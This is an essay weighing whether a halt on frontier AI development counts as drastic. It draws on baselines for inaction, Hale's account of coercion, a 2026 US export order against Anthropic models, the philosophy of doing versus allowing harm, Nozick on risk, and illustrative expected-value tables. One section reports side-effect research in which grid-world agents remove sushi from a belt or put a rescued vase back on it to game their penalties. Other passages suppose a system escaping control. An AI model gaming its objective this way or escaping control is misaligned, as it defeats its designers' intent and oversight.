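For example, "leaving the lawn as it is" can mean mowing it every week to keep the grass at its present height, or doing no work and letting the grass grow.

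### Four baselines

People who argue about a halt use at least four baselines, usually without naming them:

- The state baseline holds the present condition of the world fixed. An option counts as inaction if the world afterwards resembles the world now.
- The trajectory baseline lets present trends run on. An option counts as inaction if events go where they were already heading.
- The abstention baseline looks at one person or organisation. Anyone who withholds their own effort is inactive, whatever happens next.
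- The entitlement baseline starts from what people already have a right to do. An option counts as an intervention if it takes one of those rights away.

The table applies them to an enforced halt, to a single developer that stops of its own accord, and to continued development.

| Baseline | Enforced halt | One developer stops voluntarily | Development continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Keeps AI capability fixed but changes institutions | Changes little by itself, though rivals move on | Leaves institutions alone at first but changes capability |
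| Trajectory | Large departure | Small departure | No departure |
| Abstention | Governments act, while engineers who obey refrain | The developer refrains | Developers act, while governments partly refrain |
| Entitlement | Takes away a freedom that developers now have | Takes away nobody's rights | Takes away no developer's rights, but may violate other people's |

A voluntary stop is the closest option to inaction under every baseline except the trajectory baseline, from which it departs slightly. An enforced halt is not clearly inaction under any baseline, which supports the critics. But continued development is clearly inaction only under the trajectory baseline, so critics who call a halt active and continued development passive are relying mostly on that baseline.

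The entitlement row is the least settled. American law doesn't require a licence to train a large model, and in a free country people may generally do what the law does not forbid. A legislature could remove that freedom more easily than it could a constitutional right. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, are speech, but wants any system for licensing them to include free-speech protections regardless. People outside the companies may also have rights, such as a right not to face a serious risk they never accepted. If they do, continuing also interferes with rights, and the entitlement baseline no longer favours one side.

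### Capability and institutions

The phrase "status quo" obscures the split in the table's first row because it can refer to current AI capabilities or current institutions. The MIRI draft would keep the best models about as capable as they are now, but it would add a joint inspectorate and a research ban. Continuing development would require no new agency at first, but the models would keep improving.

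Neither a halt nor continued development would preserve for long even the half of the status quo it is supposed to protect. During a halt, existing models would keep spreading through offices, schools and armies, so society would keep changing even though the technology had stopped advancing. Without a halt, more capable models would put pressure on institutions. Amodei, who opposes a halt, has proposed placing government evaluators inside AI companies in response to that pressure.

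A person who wants to keep things as they are has to decide which things to keep. Two people who both honestly call themselves conservative can therefore disagree about which change is the break with the past. Someone who mainly values present civil liberties will say it is the inspectorate that enforces the pause, while someone who mainly values human control over the world will say it is superintelligence.

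Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* gives one of the clearest defences of the trajectory baseline. It responds to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht thinks the AI revolution is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped, because progress depends on huge, visible data centres, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht argues that a "dramatic intervention" would change these conditions, possibly for the worse.

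Leicht also calls this path "highly volatile", because it continues only if the investments keep paying off. That makes it an awkward default. If investors lost confidence next year, AI development would slow without any government action, and a government that wanted to stay on the path might have to intervene by rescuing the companies.

Leicht's case holds despite this difficulty because it depends on a judgment that the current path leads to good outcomes, which would make the path worth keeping whether or not that takes action. But a reader who expects the path to end in disaster has no reason to change their mind just because it is the current one.

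### A parallel in research on side effects

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to build AI agents that do a job without needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave software agents simple tasks in small grid worlds and deducted points for disturbing their surroundings. At each step an agent received

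task reward − β × deviation from the baseline,

where β sets how heavily side effects count. The designer has to make two separate choices, the baseline and a way of measuring how far the world has moved from it.

In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal elsewhere in the restaurant, and taking the dish off the belt doesn't slow it down. Suppose the baseline is the starting state, in which nobody has eaten the sushi, and the penalty for losing the dish is 5 points (an invented figure). The agent earns 45 points if it lets the customer eat and 50 if it takes the dish away. With this baseline, the agents did remove the dish under two of the three measures of deviation. The third measure only recorded whether the agent could still get back to the starting state. It never could, so the penalty was always at its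 maximum and didn't affect the agent's choice.

One repair is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline failed in another test, where the agent earned 50 points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise break it. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the penalty treats an intact vase as a deviation. Under five of eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

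Krakovna and colleagues prefer a baseline that compares each step with doing nothing at that step alone, which avoided both faults. They illustrate a remaining weakness with a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. An agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

None of this research concerned an AI pause, and applying it to one is only an analogy. But each fault has a recognisable counterpart:

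- A government determined to keep AI capability where it is has to interfere with everyone who is trying to raise it, including people abroad. Its aim sounds conservative, but it calls for a great deal of activity.
- A rule that the whole present must stay as it is rejects both options equally, because neither preserves the whole present. Like the penalty that never changed, it gives no help in choosing.
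- A government that paused AI for a year but still treated the old trend as normal might afterwards help companies catch up with where they would have been. It would be putting the vase back on the belt.
- If carrying on leads to a crash, almost any policy looks harmless compared with the trajectory, even a very oppressive halt. Yudkowsky's argument for accepting some risk of nuclear war has this form.

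An important limit of the analogy is that the restaurant's designers knew the customer should get the sushi, so they could call the agent's behaviour a fault. If the fish had been poisoned, taking it away would have been right. Whether a halt is more like taking away good food or poisoned food depends on how dangerous AI is, and choosing a baseline can't settle that.

The software agents also had an exact way of doing nothing, a command with the same effect as switching them off. Governments have no such command, and a state that stopped acting entirely would also stop protecting the data centres.

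### The state's part in ordinary development

The choice of baseline matters because critics of a halt often describe continued development as the option free of coercion. Robert Hale, an American law professor, attacked a similar claim about markets in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He argued that when a government protects property, it leaves the owner alone but forces everyone else to stay off the property, even people who would use it peacefully.

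In Hale's smallest example, a customer pays five cents for a bag of peanuts because the law forbids eating them without the owner's consent. Wages work the same way on a larger scale. People without property may not take food from a shop, grow it on somebody else's land or use somebody else's machines, so property law pressures them to work for an owner. Workers can put pressure on owners by withholding their labour. For Hale, incomes depend on how much pressure each side can exert.

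Frontier AI depends heavily on this kind of enforcement. A developer can fill a building with 100,000 chips because the police will stop anyone who tries to take them. Courts make suppliers deliver what they promised. An engineer who copied a secret model and gave it away could go to prison for stealing trade secrets. Without these protections, investors would be unlikely to put billions of dollars into a single project.

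American governments have also helped AI more directly. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. Local officials decide whether a data centre may be built, and utilities decide whether it gets a grid connection. Since 2022 the federal government has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and companies that would otherwise sell them face penalties if they break the rules.

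A government could slow AI somewhat by doing less. It could end subsidies and stop speeding up permits, neither of which would require inspections. But companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars of their own money would continue without this help, so withdrawing it would not halt AI development. Doing less can also speed AI up, since lifting export controls would remove some coercion and let Chinese developers buy more chips.

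Cass Sunstein made a related argument about courts in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). The title refers to *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Sunstein argued that the judges had mistaken the market for a part of nature, when it was a product of the common law of property and contract. Because they used the market as their baseline, they saw a law that changed its results as an intervention, but not the laws that produced those results.

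The legal scholar David Bernstein, in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), argues that this is wrong as history. He says the judges did not regard the common law as natural or try to preserve an existing distribution of wealth, and that the Court abandoned *Lochner* for reasons other than discovering a mistake about baselines. Bernstein may well be right about the judges, but the point about AI does not depend on what they believed. Legislatures and courts made the rules that let a company own a model and keep it secret, and could have made different ones.

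### How much coercion

Hale's argument shows that continued development involves coercion, but not that it involves as much as a halt would. Hale also did not mean to condemn property by calling it coercive, writing that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it".

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski thinks Hale's concept is too broad to be useful. In *Are Markets Coercive?*, Zwolinski points out that the law also protects people's bodies from others who want to use them. By Hale's reasoning, someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it. If so much counts as coercion, the term is no help in identifying the arrangements that deserve criticism. Zwolinski would still call property coercive, but would judge how serious the coercion is by whether people have alternatives, whether it affects their vital interests and how widely it spreads power.

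By these tests a halt is usually the more coercive option. The law that stops a start-up from using Google's chips still lets it buy or rent others, whereas a worldwide ban on large training runs would leave it no lawful way to do the same work. The ban would also give a small council power over an activity that many companies and governments now control separately. But very few people need to train a frontier model to live well, and most of those who do could find other work. The ban is therefore less serious than its worldwide scope suggests, though this does not make searching people's home computers any less serious.

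Defenders of the present arrangement can add that property and contract are general rules. The police protect a data centre as they would a bakery, without asking what the chips are computing, and no official has to decide whether a model is dangerous. A halt would need a new regime for one technology, with its own inspectors and forbidden subjects. Officials with new powers and little precedent may make more mistakes, and their decisions are hard to predict. Hale's argument does not remove this difference between enforcing general rules and enforcing a halt.

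It would count for more if general rules were all that governed AI today.

### The order of June 2026

In early June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to withdraw the models everywhere because it could not check the nationality of so many users.

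The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile and says it undercuts global safety and governance.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein notes in Lawfare that this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Almost all earlier AI controls covered chips. The Biden administration added model weights to the control list, but Trump rescinded that rule after returning to office. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented because it targeted people who merely used a model.

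The order took two of the world's most advanced models off the market without a new law or treaty, and it came from a government that opposed AI regulation and had just ruled out licensing. "Letting development continue" therefore already includes a government that can stop the use of a particular model when it chooses. The order was still not a halt, because Anthropic could keep training, other companies could keep selling, and the restriction soon ended.

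The order also singled out Anthropic's models instead of setting a general rule. Just Security found the reason unclear and reported speculation about a link to an earlier dispute, in which the Department of War had named the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

In August, the administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models. The framework is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary only in name. It was still secret in October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

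So the objection to a special regime for one technology applies to current American policy as well as to a halt. A halt could be more even-handed, because a published limit on training compute would bind every developer, whereas the June order named one company. But a law that forbids everyone to train large models would restrict far more people, and for far longer, than the June order, which disrupted Anthropic for three weeks.

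### Restraint over other technologies

Special regulatory regimes are common. Drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors all have one, and a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts builds on this point in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), where she answers people who assume that holding back a technology would be a radical step nobody has taken before.

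Grace lists technologies that seem to have substantial economic value but have developed much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration also banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. That case also shows that restraint can lead to deaths, and Grace describes some of this caution as probably excessive.

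Technologies can also go undeveloped for decades when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think and leave room for choice.

Restraint does not require a treaty or the police. Some people find Victorian dress more beautiful than modern clothes, but almost nobody goes out in it because it would look odd. For AI, Grace suggests researchers could agree to avoid certain experiments, investors could move their money to safer work, and journals could confirm a result without publishing the details. The physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged something like this in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

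These examples make it hard to call restraint itself drastic, at least if drastic means novel, but they are weaker evidence about an enforced halt. Most of the restrictions on Grace's list are national, and most slow a technology down or attach conditions to it. France kept building reactors when other countries lost interest, and nobody threatened to bomb the reactors to stop it. Human cloning comes closest to a worldwide stop, but few people want to clone humans. Grace's list also consists of guesses about value, as the essay says, so it can't show how often countries have given up something as profitable as AI.

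Grace defines slowing down broadly, to include shifting effort from risky projects to others and stopping some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. The argument that restraint is an ordinary practice applies to much of that range, but it supports drug-style approval for frontier models better than it supports a worldwide ban with penalties for countries that refuse.

### Whose inaction

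Many of the gentler measures on Grace's list are ones a laboratory, an investor or a scientist could take alone. They look passive because whoever takes them just stops contributing. A government that imposed the same measures by law would be acting. Arguments about a halt often go wrong by switching between the contributor's point of view and the government's.

For a laboratory, doing nothing would seem to mean not training the next model. This becomes uncertain once a training run has started, because the run may last for months, and an executive has to give an order to end it but need not do anything to let it continue. Hale discusses a driver who has set a car in motion and then fails to brake. Everyone says that the driver "ran over" the victim, although strictly speaking the wrong was a failure to act. Few people would accept "I did nothing" as an excuse from the driver, and it would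 be no better an excuse from an executive whose training run had already started.

For a government, inaction usually means leaving the laboratories alone, though a government that subsidises chip factories is already intervening to some extent. The effect of inaction depends on the law already in force. An official who ignores a company's file lets the project go ahead if the company may build unless somebody objects, but stops it if the company needs a permit. After the June order, foreign users needed American approval to use Anthropic's two models, so the models would have stayed off the market if the Commerce Department had done nothing more. Under the MIRI draft, a medium-sized training run cannot begin until inspectors approve it.

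A legislature can therefore decide in advance what will happen if later officials do nothing. Once a halt is law, it stays in force until a later parliament votes to end it. Opponents of restarting AI might then argue that restarting is the more drastic intervention. Whether people should defer to the default is a separate question.

Voters are in a different position again, because they choose between two policies that other people will carry out. A voter who stays at home on election day neither builds a model nor bans one, and a single vote for either policy will almost never change the result. A voter who opposes a halt because it is the active option is describing what officials would do, but engineers at the AI companies would also be acting if there were no halt.

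The confusion has its most serious consequences between countries. A government that never signed the agreement and lets a local company build a data centre has, from its own point of view, done nothing. A coalition enforcing a halt could treat that inaction as grounds for sanctions, and eventually for destroying the data centre.

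## Whether blocking other people's work is doing harm

A coalition that bombs a data centre harms the owner and anyone inside. Some critics of a halt say it would also harm a much larger group, the patients who would have lived if AI had found a cure in time. In 2026, two readers argued about these patients in the LessWrong comments on Nick Bostrom's paper about the timing of superintelligence.

### The surgeon and the retired scientist

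One advocate of accelerating AI wrote that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. Somebody who prevents the development of a cancer cure harms a patient who dies for lack of it, and calling the cure a "foregone benefit" does not help the patient.

The other reader objected that this was not harming anyone. A patient could sue a factory whose emissions caused their cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure, or an agency that refused a grant. The accelerationist replied that someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head and stops a life-saving operation harms the patient. On this view, a government that forces AI companies to stop also harms patients, while a scientist who chooses other work does not.

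The objector agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that this is because he uses force, since a surgeon who walks out mid-operation also harms the patient. Forcing a scientist to retire, the objector argued, harms the scientist, not the people whom a later discovery might have saved. This is a good reply, because the patient in both surgery cases already has a claim to the surgeon's help, and nobody has that kind of claim to a drug that does not exist.

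The accelerationist asked why it mattered whether anyone could sue, since the patient would be dead either way. The objector conceded that a person who dies suffers a harm, but held that the disease is responsible for it, not whoever slowed the research. The objector also argued that people have no right to the results of a scientist's work unless public money has already paid for it. The objector's main complaint was about the word "harm". People demand a stronger justification for a policy that harms than for one that fails to help, so the objector thought the word put an extra burden on supporters of regulation. The objector noted that Bostrom writes of "cost" instead.

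When someone pointed out that the cancer example assumes a cure with no serious dangers for anyone else, the accelerationist conceded that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) makes a similar case for acceleration, based on faster medicine and greater prosperity for billions of people alive today.

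The choice of words matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When the safer plan was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same plan was described as leaving 400 to die, only 22% chose it. "Harm" and "foregone benefit" can likewise describe the same deaths. In another experiment, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral opinion of an act influences whether they classify it as doing or allowing. Someone who already dislikes a halt may therefore be more likely to call it killing.

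Wording does not explain everything, though. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a driver taking five people to hospital for a snakebite antidote. The driver can get there in time only by running over someone lying in the road. All six people stand to lose their lives, however the case is described, yet running the person over still seems wrong.

### Doing and allowing

Someone who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who watches a swimmer drown allows it. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, think this difference doesn't matter in itself. Most other moral philosophers think doing harm requires more justification than allowing it.

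James Rachels challenged the distinction between killing and letting die with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels argued that if Jones is as bad as Smith, killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how strong a justification each needs, not how bad each is without one. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter a house without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse.

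Philippa Foot, who did much to start the modern debate, described four ways in which a person can be connected to a harmful sequence of events:

- starting it;
- keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped;
- removing an obstacle that would have stopped it;
- failing to stop it.

She counted the first two as doing harm and the others as allowing it. An inspector who closes a data centre does not give anyone cancer or make a tumour grow. On Foot's account, then, a halt could at most remove an obstacle to a patient's disease, which counts as allowing harm.

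The inspector is active, but acting is not the same as doing harm. In an example of Jonathan Bennett's, a donor telephones an attorney to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child. The donor has acted, but many people would say that the donor only let the child die. An actor who stays home on the night of a performance, on the other hand, ruins it by not acting. So critics can be right that a halt is the active option without having shown that it does harm.

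### Stopping a rescuer

Removing an obstacle is the most disputed of Foot's four categories and the most similar to halting AI development. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net underneath, and an enemy of the jumper pulls it away. Almost everyone would call that killing. Now suppose that an accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of a client's income to save people in a distant village, and the client telephones to stop it. That looks much more like letting people die, although in both cases someone has removed what would have saved a life.

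Both examples come from Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). To tell them apart, McMahan proposes that taking away protection is killing if the protection was already working, complete and able to continue by itself, and letting die if it was still in progress and needed more from the person who withdrew it. It also matters who supplied the protection. The client was withdrawing their own money, but the net was part of someone else's rescue.

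A developer that stops voluntarily is in the same position as the client. It uses its own chips and staff, any cure would take years of further work, and no patient depends on it yet. By McMahan's test, the developer at most lets people die, and only if its next model would have led to a cure.

The test gives no clear answer when a government stops an AI developer. The government resembles the enemy who takes away the net at the fire, because it did not supply the work it is ending. But the aid that work might produce does not exist yet, so closing the laboratory is more like closing a workshop where somebody hopes to invent a net than like pulling one from under a falling person.

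Kamm explains why the government still bears more responsibility than the company. When one person lets another die, the victim loses only the life they would have had with that person's help. If a company stops working on a cure, patients lose the company's help, which it was free to withhold. If the government stops the company, patients lose help that the company would have given them had the government left it alone.

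Several philosophers therefore put such cases in their own category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He considers it morally equal to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse when the person who takes away the resources the victim needs doesn't own them. Timothy Hall thinks the answer depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling harm, and argue that people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

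A halt fits this middle category. Hanser's reasoning implies that blocking the use of the chips and the engineers' labour is worse than declining to pay for it, because neither belongs to the government. Hall's implies that the company has a stronger complaint than the patient, because it has a right to its chips while the patient has no right to a discovery. *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?*, an essay on the same distinction, mentions a milder case, in which a reviewer's comments lead a funder to reject a grant application it would otherwise have approved. A patient may die years later for want of the discovery, but few people would call the reviewer a killer. The scientist can look for money elsewhere, whereas an enforced halt leaves the company no alternative, so the government's act falls somewhere between the reviewer's and the gunman's.

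A halt could be closer to the gunman's case depending on how it treats existing AI. Fiona Woollard argues that removing a barrier can count as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim. Confiscating a sick person's medicine is much worse than preventing someone from inventing it. The MIRI draft avoids most of this problem by letting people keep using existing models, but it would switch off any chips whose work inspectors could not identify. If a hospital were using those chips to plan treatment, its patients would lose help they were already receiving.

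### When the operation endangers the ward

The surgeon in the LessWrong exchange endangers nobody. Suppose instead that the operation uses a gas that may explode and kill 100 other people in the ward. If the chance of an explosion is one in ten, operating kills ten people on average to save one. A guard who stops the surgeon at gunpoint still leaves the patient to die, but is now protecting the ward, and most people would want the guard to intervene. If the chance is one in a million, the guard leaves the patient to die while sparing the ward almost no risk.

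The two versions involve the same force and differ only in the danger. The surgeon example therefore works as an objection to a halt only if AI development is safe enough, which makes the accelerationist's concession about low risk essential to the argument.

If blocking developers' work is not doing harm, it may be the developers who are doing harm. In Foot's terms, a company whose system escaped control and killed people would have started the harmful sequence. Frances Howard-Snyder has a case that undermines companies' common excuse that a rival would have built the same system anyway. One assassin shoots a man while a second waits across the street, ready to shoot if the first hesitates. The victim would have died anyway, but the first assassin still killed him. The example only helps classify the act as doing or allowing harm, because engineers at an AI company, unlike the assassin,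 are not trying to kill anyone. Philosophers disagree about how much force a defender may use against people who endanger others without meaning to.

Consent makes the case harder still. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, but patients normally decide whether to have surgery. One commenter objected that Bostrom's models let a social planner choose the date of the operation regardless of what the patient wants. Superintelligence would also expose everyone to the risk at the same time. An 80-year-old with cancer might welcome odds that a healthy parent of small children would refuse, and no policy can respect both wishes.

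The parent, however, wants protection from a danger that other people would create, while the 80-year-old wants a treatment that nobody has invented and can have it only if others are exposed to that danger. Foot and Quinn both hold that rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to be helped. If they are correct, the parent has the stronger claim, provided the danger is serious. The 80-year-old would still lose something real, and a government that dismissed the loss as nobody's fault would be treating a sick person badly.

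A government has a special duty to protect its citizens, which a bystander doesn't have, but it also has a special duty not to harm them. Together, these duties don't obviously make it easier or harder for a government than for a bystander to justify harming some citizens to protect others. A government's duty to its own citizens also doesn't entitle it to do more harm to foreigners.

### Nozick on risky acts

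Even libertarians, who might be expected to oppose a halt most firmly because it takes away a freedom that developers now have, could accept one that protects people from having their own rights violated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes Nozick's later view that a society should force people only to respect negative rights, which are rights against interference. On this view, a society can't halt AI just because the world would be happier without it. A libertarian therefore needs to know when a mere risk counts as a violation of rights.

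Robert Nozick took up this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to answer anarchists. He wanted to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights, even though some people would refuse to join it and insist on enforcing their own rights. Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, a review of the book, identifies the crucial cases as those in which one of these independents only risks violating other people's rights.

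One solution is to let people take risks as long as they pay for any damage. Nozick objected that people would live in fear of being hurt, and those who escaped injury would get nothing for the fear. He also objected that some injuries, above all death, leave nobody to compensate. Both objections apply to AI with unusual force, because a system that killed everyone would also leave no one to pay the compensation. For smaller accidents, such as an AI agent wiping a company's records, payment afterward could work well.

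Forbidding every risk would be no better, since it would stop people from driving or running a chemical plant. Nozick considered drawing a line with a formula, on which an act violates a person's rights if

probability of harm × severity of harm ≥ a fixed value.

Nozick's formula caps the expected harm that anyone may impose on another person, so the worse the harm, the smaller the permitted chance of it. But Nozick could not find a principled way to set the cap. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, the cap can be no higher than the harm of losing a penny. For a person who values their life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is already that bad. A cap this low would outlaw much of ordinary life. The formula explains why a small chance of human extinction might justify a ban, but it doesn't determine how small a chance is enough.

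Nozick was more definite about compensation. Suppose the state forbids a man with epilepsy to drive. He might never have hurt anyone, and driving is a normal part of life that most other people may still enjoy. Nozick thought those who gain safety from the ban should compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping to pay for taxis. But they would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers, or to a manufacturer they stopped from using an efficient but dangerously unstable process.

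An AI company that wants to train a frontier model looks most like the manufacturer. Very few people do such work, and a firm can live without it. On Nozick's view, its shareholders would have no claim to the profits they had hoped for. People restricted because a halt's rules have to be broad would have better claims, such as a university that is no longer allowed to train medium-sized models, or a mathematician whose field becomes a forbidden subject. MIRI's proposal to pay former AI developers for safer work would cover some of them. Patients would get nothing under this principle, because a halt doesn't forbid them to do anything. A government would still have good reason to spend more on ordinary medical research during a halt.

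Nozick also thought that the state should not forbid a harmless act just because somebody might later decide to do wrong with its results. This principle separates two reasons for a halt that supporters often give together. If a system might escape control as soon as its developer trains or runs it, the training itself is dangerous, even if nobody later decides to do wrong. If the fear is that a dictator might use an obedient system to oppress people, the harm depends on the dictator, and by Nozick's principle the state should restrain the dictator rather than the developer. But if nobody could restrain a dictator who already had the system, the principle would not prevent the harm, so it may be too permissive about dangerous inventions.

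Many philosophers reject Nozick's larger argument. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that it fails at every step. A defender of a halt can accept this, because the case for a halt needs only the much weaker claim that someone may forbid others to impose a grave risk. Even many anarchists allow people to defend themselves.

### How much force the danger justifies

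Nozick's formula gives no number, but societies already set limits on risk. British safety regulators have treated a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as the most that an industrial hazard should normally impose on a member of the public, which comes to about 0.1% over ten years. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade would be ten times that limit, and Paul Christiano's 50% estimate for a headlong race would be 500 times it. By this standard, stopping can be justified without near certainty of disaster.

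Two things weaken the comparison. First, the limit is meant for people who live near a plant and gain little from it, whereas advanced AI could greatly benefit the same people it endangers. A dying patient may sensibly accept an operation with a 10% risk of death. Second, regulators can study past explosions and leaks, but estimates of AI risk are mostly expert judgment. Sincere fear isn't enough to justify a halt, because it would also allow people who are afraid of vaccines to close the factories that make them. A government that wants to halt AI therefore needs evidence that people who don't share its fears can examine, and it needs better evidence the more force it intends to use.

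Small projects raise a different problem because their risks add up. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each add a 0.001% chance of catastrophe. Each is far below the limit of 0.1%, but together they create a risk of about 1%. A government may have to restrict all of them, even though none has done anything very dangerous alone. Such a restriction is easier to justify as a shared rule, like a limit on pollution, than as defending others against an attacker. It would be wrong to punish a student with a few old servers as if the student had endangered the world.

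Defence of others is normally justified only when it is necessary, so a government should not impose a halt if testing and licensing would reduce the danger just as much. Any halt should exempt medical systems that are too narrow to be dangerous, as both Dan Hendrycks and the MIRI draft would, because that would save patients with little loss of safety. The halt also has to work. If a guard stops one surgeon while another uses the same gas in the next room, the first surgeon's patient dies and no one is protected. Making a worldwide halt work may require force against states that refuse to join.

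The harm must also be proportionate to the danger. Kamm's test uses a runaway trolley that a bystander can divert from five people to one. Many people think the bystander may divert it. But if there are five people on each track, the bystander must leave the trolley alone. A halt expected to lead to as many deaths as it prevented would fail this test. Judith Jarvis Thomson eventually concluded that the bystander may not divert the trolley even to save five, because people who would not turn it on themselves have no right to turn it on a stranger. Her objection has less force against a halt, since the officials who imposed one would also grow old and ill without the cures AI might have found.

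Each measure has to pass these tests separately, because evidence that easily justifies a fine may fall far short of justifying an airstrike. A fine for an illegal training run costs a company money, a research ban may end a scientist's career, and an airstrike may kill a night cleaner who has no role in developing AI.

A government that forces a company to close its laboratory owes an explanation to the company, its staff and its patients, whereas a company that chooses to close its own laboratory owes patients little explanation. But being harder to justify does not make an act worse, as Quinn's example of the police officers shows. Developers who put other people's lives at risk without asking them also have to justify what they do.

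## Whether a halt is the riskier gamble

A halt needs more force than unregulated development, but the force an option needs does not determine how risky it is. Critics who call a halt drastic often mean that it is a gamble, because it could end in war or tyranny, whereas without one, development would carry on much as before. "Risky", however, has at least three meanings.

### Spread, average and permanence

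Expected value is the average of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. It is separate from variance, which is the spread around that average, and from irreversibility. A couple who move their savings from a bank account into one company's shares increase the variance, and perhaps the expected value, but they can sell the shares next week.

A person who knows only that a policy is coercive can't tell whether its outcomes vary widely, are poor on average or are permanent. Police who close a mountain road before a snowstorm coerce every driver who wanted to cross, but they also narrow the range of outcomes, since everyone is delayed and no one is caught in an avalanche. Whether the drivers gain on average depends on how likely an avalanche was. The police can reopen the road in the morning. Dynamiting it would keep drivers off just as firmly, but the police couldn't quickly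 reverse that.

### An example with invented values

Suppose that a future in which people safely build advanced AI as soon as possible is worth 100, and a permanent disaster is worth 0. If development continues, the result is 100 unless AI causes a disaster, which has probability p. A halt has three possible results:

- an 85% chance that it works and people get safe AI later, worth 90;
- a 10% chance that some countries race in secret, worth 40;
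- a 5% chance of a lasting tyranny, worth 0.

The average value of the halt is

0.85 × 90 + 0.10 × 40 + 0.05 × 0 = 80.5.

Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 24. Continuing has an average of 100 × (1 − p) and a standard deviation of 100 × √(p × (1 − p)).

| Chance of disaster (p) | Average if development continues | Standard deviation | Comparison with the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
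| 3% | 97 | 17 | Continuing has the better average and the narrower spread |
| 10% | 90 | 30 | Continuing has the better average, the halt the narrower spread |
| 30% | 70 | 46 | The halt has the better average and the narrower spread |
| 97% | 3 | 17 | The halt has the better average, continuing the narrower spread |

The halt has the lower variance once p exceeds about 6%, but the higher average only once p exceeds 19.5%. Between those figures, the choice depends on how much average value a person would give up for a more predictable result. The bottom row shows why variance alone is a poor basis for the choice, since a nearly certain disaster is very predictable. The threshold is different again for permanent outcomes. The halt has a 5% chance of ending permanently in the worst outcome, so it is the more likely of the two options to end there only if p is below 5%.

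These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but they show that the dispute depends on both how dangerous AI is and how dangerous the halt is. If the chance of tyranny were 15% and the chance of success 75%, continuing would have the better average outcome until p reached 28.5%. The example also assumes that a successful halt removes the danger from AI entirely. If it only halved the danger, the threshold would rise from 19.5% to about 32%, even with the original 5% chance of tyranny.

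### Current estimates of the danger

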